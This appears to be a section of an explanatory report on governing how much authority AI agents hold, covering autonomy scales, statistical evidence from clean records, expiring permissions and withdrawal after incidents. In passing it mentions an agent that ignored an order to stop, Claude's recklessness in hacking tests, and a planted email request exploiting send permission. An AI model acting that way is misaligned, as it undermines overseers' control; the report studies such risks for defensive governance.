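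The comparison is biased, though, because authorities with legal powers investigated the MAX and Cruise after people were hurt, while nearly everything known about the cooling systems and the chemical plant comes from the companies that built or bought them. Similar shortcuts may have occurred there but gone unnoticed because they caused no accident.

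## Setting, widening and withdrawing authority

An owner has to decide how much authority an agent starts with and, later, what would justify giving it more or taking some away. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for the first decision that the oil company ExxonMobil has applied to two of its AI systems. Reviewers rate a system's capability from C1 to C5, then assign it an allowed level of autonomy from A1 to A5. The autonomy level can't be higher than the capability rating.

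| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | What people do at this A level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns and returns results | Performs one bounded task when called | Do the work, with the agent as a tool |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends but doesn't act | Make the decisions and carry them out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a set task | Carries out tasks with several steps | Supervise, and approve or reverse actions |
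| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints | Set the goal and constraints, and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts to changes | Makes operating decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

The procedure works as follows:

1. Reviewers rate the capability of the whole system, including what its parts can do together.
2. They start from the matching autonomy level, so a C4 system starts at A4.
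3. They assess the risk at that level with the company's existing questionnaires. They consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, who would be accountable, and what safeguards exist.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, they move down one level and assess it again.
5. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company doesn't deploy the system until somebody redesigns it.

### Two systems at ExxonMobil

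The first system finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent directs four specialized agents and can use several of them in turn for one request. Each of the four would rate only C3 alone, but Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4 because together the agents can find a gap, work out its cause and start a job to fill it.

At A4, the system could start repair jobs unsupervised. A bad job could corrupt other systems that use the data, or introduce errors that nobody notices, so the company rejected that level. At A3, a person monitors the results and approves the repairs that matter most. The company accepted the risk at A3 because people can check the output against known data and reverse a repair. But they can reverse a bad repair only if they find the error, so being able to reverse repairs gives little protection against the unnoticed errors that led the company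 to reject A4.

The second system advises engineers, who have to review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It searches databases, reads equipment drawings and runs sizing calculations. Its C3 rating gave it a starting level of A3, which would let it act under supervision, but ExxonMobil lowered this to A2. A sizing mistake can't be undone once the part is down a well, there is often no outside data to check an answer against, and the right answer may depend on an engineer's experience. The system therefore presents its findings, and engineers make every consequential decision. This works only if the engineers keep checking the advice, which people tend to do less carefully as they come to trust a system.

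### Levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues also use five levels, named after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch the agent or switch it off but not redirect it.

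The same number can mean different things in the two schemes. ExxonMobil's data-repair system is rated A3, but its supervisor mainly approves consequential actions, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' level 4. A vendor who promises a "level 3" agent without naming the scale therefore tells the customer very little.

The schemes also have different purposes. Feng and colleagues describe how a user and an agent work together, and Zheng and colleagues object that this gives an organization no way to assess capability or the consequences of a mistake. Feng and colleagues do propose an outside check. A developer would submit an agent with evidence of how it behaves, and a third party would test it and certify the highest level at which it may operate. ExxonMobil, by contrast, rates its own systems.

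### Problems with a single level

A single level can hide differences between actions. The data-repair system can safely read logs without supervision, but it can't safely start every repair job without it. If one level covers both, either the owner supervises harmless reading or the agent gets too much freedom to make repairs. Zheng and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect some of the oil-field adviser's tasks to move up to A3 before others. A3 is itself broad, covering both an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks but whose actions people can reverse.

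The capability scale measures what kind of work a system can do, but not how reliably. A C4 agent that fails half the time has the same maximum as one that fails once in 1,000 attempts. The maximum can also be too strict, since it would rule out Feng and colleagues' unattended calculator agent, which could do almost no harm.

Self-assessment is a more serious weakness, because a company that wants the savings from an agent has a reason to find the risk acceptable. Boeing's role in certifying its own 737 MAX showed this danger. ExxonMobil at least has trained risk advisers and a record of each project, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe any outside review.

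They say the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk, but they report no error rates or near misses and no comparison with the same systems at another level. The data-repair system might have worked just as well at A4, or it might be causing unnoticed errors at A3. The cases usefully show that a large company can use the procedure, but they don't show that the company's choices were right.

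### What a clean record proves

Owners often widen an agent's authority because it has worked for a while without a failure. Suppose that each action has the same chance p of failing, and that failures are independent. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean record of n actions rules out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the record can't rule out:

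p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an owner needs about 30,000 actions without a failure.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need 30 days to complete 30,000 actions. If a person spent 20 seconds checking each one, the checks would take 167 hours and cost $10,000 at $60 an hour. Ten days without a failure would be much weaker evidence than 30, since an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 actions would have a 37% chance of completing ten days without failing.

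Taneja and Weber (2026) use the exact formula in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to decide when an agent's commands should no longer need approval. The table adds the 1-in-10,000 case to their figures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

They criticize the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten actions are too few to tell a very unreliable agent from a perfect one. Ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, though this doesn't mean the eleventh action has a 25.9% chance of failing.

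In Taneja and Weber's design, a rejected action sets the count back to zero. This sounds strict, but it gives an unreliable agent as many attempts as it needs. The average number of approvals before an agent completes n clean actions in a row is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

An agent that fails 5% of the time would take 392 approvals on average to reach 59 successes in a row, and one that fails 10% of the time would take about 5,000. The 95% confidence applies to one run of 59 actions chosen in advance, not to the best run in a long history, so an owner should also look at the total number of failures.

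A low failure rate may still be too high for unattended work. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate will fail five times on average in 1,000 actions. Taneja and Weber therefore exclude 13 of their 33 classes of action from automatic approval, however good the record. The excluded classes include destructive commands, changes to access rights and running code straight from the internet.

### Changes that break the inference

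The rule of three assumes that future actions will be like past ones, and a new model breaks that assumption. The 30,000 clean actions show how the old model behaved, but the new one may be better on average and still fail at something the old one handled well. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so an owner who needed 30 days to build a record for each model would spend about 40% of the time between releases building it.

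A new task has the same effect, even with the same model. If only 30 of an agent's 30,000 clean actions were deletions, the record can't rule out a 9.5% failure rate for deletions.

A clean record also does not protect against a later attacker. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test that ends before deployment can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the test is over.

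The actions may also be less independent than they look. If an agent repeats one routine job 30,000 times, the owner learns a lot about that job but little about anything else. The record may also partly reflect the reviewer. Taneja and Weber point out that approved actions are the ones a person let through, so they show how often the agent fails under review. The owner wants to know how often it will fail once review stops. Reviewers also miss failures, as Anthropic's hired testers usually did, and the record then understates how often the agent fails.

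Formal certificates depend on similar conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical limits on agents' risk, warns that its certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test. Similarly, when a vendor uses tests to widen authority for many customers at once, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the evidence is weaker for customers whose work differs from what was tested.

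### Permissions that expire

One response is to let authority lapse unless somebody renews it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the agent keeps a small set of permanent permissions and borrows others within a range its owner has approved. More powerful permissions have shorter leases, such as 60 minutes for reading a code repository and 20 minutes for changing it. A borrowed permission ends when the lease expires, the agent gives it back, or the agent runs out of a budget, which more powerful permissions use up faster.

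In a short simulation, an agent repairing a failed software build first requests temporary read access. It requests write access only after finding the fault, and gives up both when it finishes. It holds write access for 6 minutes, compared with 20 if it had requested both at the start. The numbers were chosen for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that real agents would limit their access this much.

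There is a little direct evidence that expiry helps. In Yu and colleagues' small email trial, a planted request succeeded only while the agent still had permission to send. However, Surapani and colleagues note that a credential can expire in the middle of a job and interrupt the work, and that users who have to renew permissions too often may grant broad, lasting ones instead. An attacker could also deliberately use up an agent's budget to stop its legitimate work.

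*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much work is lost when each permission lasts for a single task. A small language model read a description of the task and chose from 15 permissions, within a fixed limit for each department. The 100 test tasks came from an invented company.

Compared with granting every permission, this removed 84.4% of the agent's exposure, a measure that gives dangerous permissions more weight. The department limits alone removed 27.9%. But 21% of the tasks lacked a permission they needed, more than twice the maximum that Noyan had set in advance for practical use. If a person took five minutes to fix each affected task, every 1,000 tasks run would add 17.5 hours of work. The 84.4% also slightly overstates the benefit, because it includes needed permissions that the model removed by mistake.

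### Authority that follows current evidence

Shajari's system reduces an agent's authority when the evidence for it no longer applies, whereas an expiry date is fixed in advance. In one test, a trading agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, based on an evaluation in normal market conditions. When the simulated market moved outside those conditions, the software cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and required human approval. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal.

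Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, while changing a dashboard's color theme had no effect. The right limit depends on the owner's policy as well as the evidence. After the same market change, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with orders of up to $5,000.

Shajari also tested what happens to an action approved before the change. The software gives the agent's authority a new version number whenever it changes. After the move from version 1 to version 2, Shajari submitted an order approved under version 1, and the software rejected it before it reached the simulated broker. Without this check, an order waiting in a queue could go through under a limit that no longer applied.

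These tests confirm that the software follows its rules, but not that it would notice a real market disruption in time or prevent losses. Shajari didn't test it with an outside broker. Recalculating authority took about four millionths of a second, not counting the time needed to collect new evidence, such as an evaluation of a replacement model. Until that evidence arrives, the agent can't do the work it has lost permission for, even if it would have done it well.

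Some of the evidence may come from the agent itself, such as a log it wrote or a test it ran. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, therefore want the owner to fix a ceiling that no amount of good performance can raise. If B is the ceiling and P is the authority that the evidence would support, the agent receives

P ∩ B.

Only a new decision by the owner can change B, the ceiling on the agent's authority. UN Regulation 157 similarly sets a general maximum speed and requires separate approval for each carmaker's system within that limit. Zhang and Zhang prove that their design keeps an agent below its ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action correctly, but they haven't measured how the design performs in use. Choosing the ceiling is also difficult, because a low one interrupts useful work and a high one offers little protection.

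### Review after an update

A new model is an obvious reason to review an agent's authority. Zhang and Zhang list other changes that can make an old permission out of date:

- new instructions, skills or stored memories
- new tools or credentials
- delegation to another agent
- a move to a riskier phase of the task
- outside text that becomes part of the agent's lasting instructions
- a weaker sandbox, approval rule or log

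When a coding agent moves from testing a program to releasing it, the agent and its tools stay the same, but its mistakes now reach customers. Reviewing every small change would take too much time, so Zhang and Zhang propose that the owner specify in advance which changes leave a permission in force. Any other change would suspend it.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple way to start the review. The owner runs the old and new versions on the same requests and measures how often they choose different outcomes, such as acting, refusing or asking a person:

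D = share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes.

If the versions differ on 12 of 1,000 saved requests, D is 1.2%, and a person can examine those 12 cases closely. D misses some errors, because both versions may decide to issue a refund while only the new one sends it to the wrong customer. *RADE* therefore recommends also checking the content of the answers and adding fresh requests that the old set didn't cover.

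*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends trying an update on a small part of the real work and returning to the old version automatically if safety metrics get worse. This delays improvements, so the survey suggests strict reviews for high-impact tools and lighter ones for read-only assistants. The owner also needs to test the recovery procedure. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with upgrades to robots and similar systems, points out that a new version may fail in a way that the old procedure can't handle.

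Even a careful review can miss a serious problem, as Anthropic's pre-release checks missed Claude's recklessness in hacking tests.

### Withdrawal after an incident

Zheng and colleagues say that ExxonMobil could move its data-repair system from A3 back to A2 if conditions changed, but they don't say which conditions would require it. Settling this in advance is better, because after an incident the people who depend on the agent will want to keep it running. Reasonable grounds for withdrawal include a safeguard that has stopped working, a change that the original approval didn't cover, and an action beyond the agent's authority, even a harmless one.

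Some proposals would withdraw authority automatically. In *Soei* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, an agent earns a level of autonomy for one type of task at a time. It loses that level if its results in tests or real use cross a set threshold, for example after a model upgrade. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also calls for continuous checks and automatic revocation. It would let agents hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse.

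Singh tested automatic withdrawal against a simulated attacker that could see the monitor's rule. Continued monitoring that could permanently revoke the agent's permission reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. The agent also completed fewer tasks, so violations fell partly because it did less work.

Withdrawal has to take effect outside the agent, for example at the mail server, because an agent may ignore an order to stop, as Yue's did. Speed also matters. Cruise's driverless permits stayed valid for 22 days after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian, until California suspended them. But withdrawing authority can mean losing considerable work, as when the Air Force's restriction on Patriot in effect took the system out of action.

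Owners can reduce this loss by withdrawing only the authority that the incident calls into question. If the data-repair system started a bad job, ExxonMobil could require people to start all repair jobs while the system continued to look for gaps. People would then have to do the repairs themselves, and some gaps would stay open longer.

An owner also needs a rule for restoring authority. If conditions haven't changed, the earlier record still counts after one failure, but the owner needs more evidence. With one failure in n actions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n for no failures, so supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 actions instead of 30,000. At 1,000 actions a day, that adds 17 days. If the owner has retrained the agent or replaced its model to fix the problem, the old record no longer applies and the count restarts from zero.
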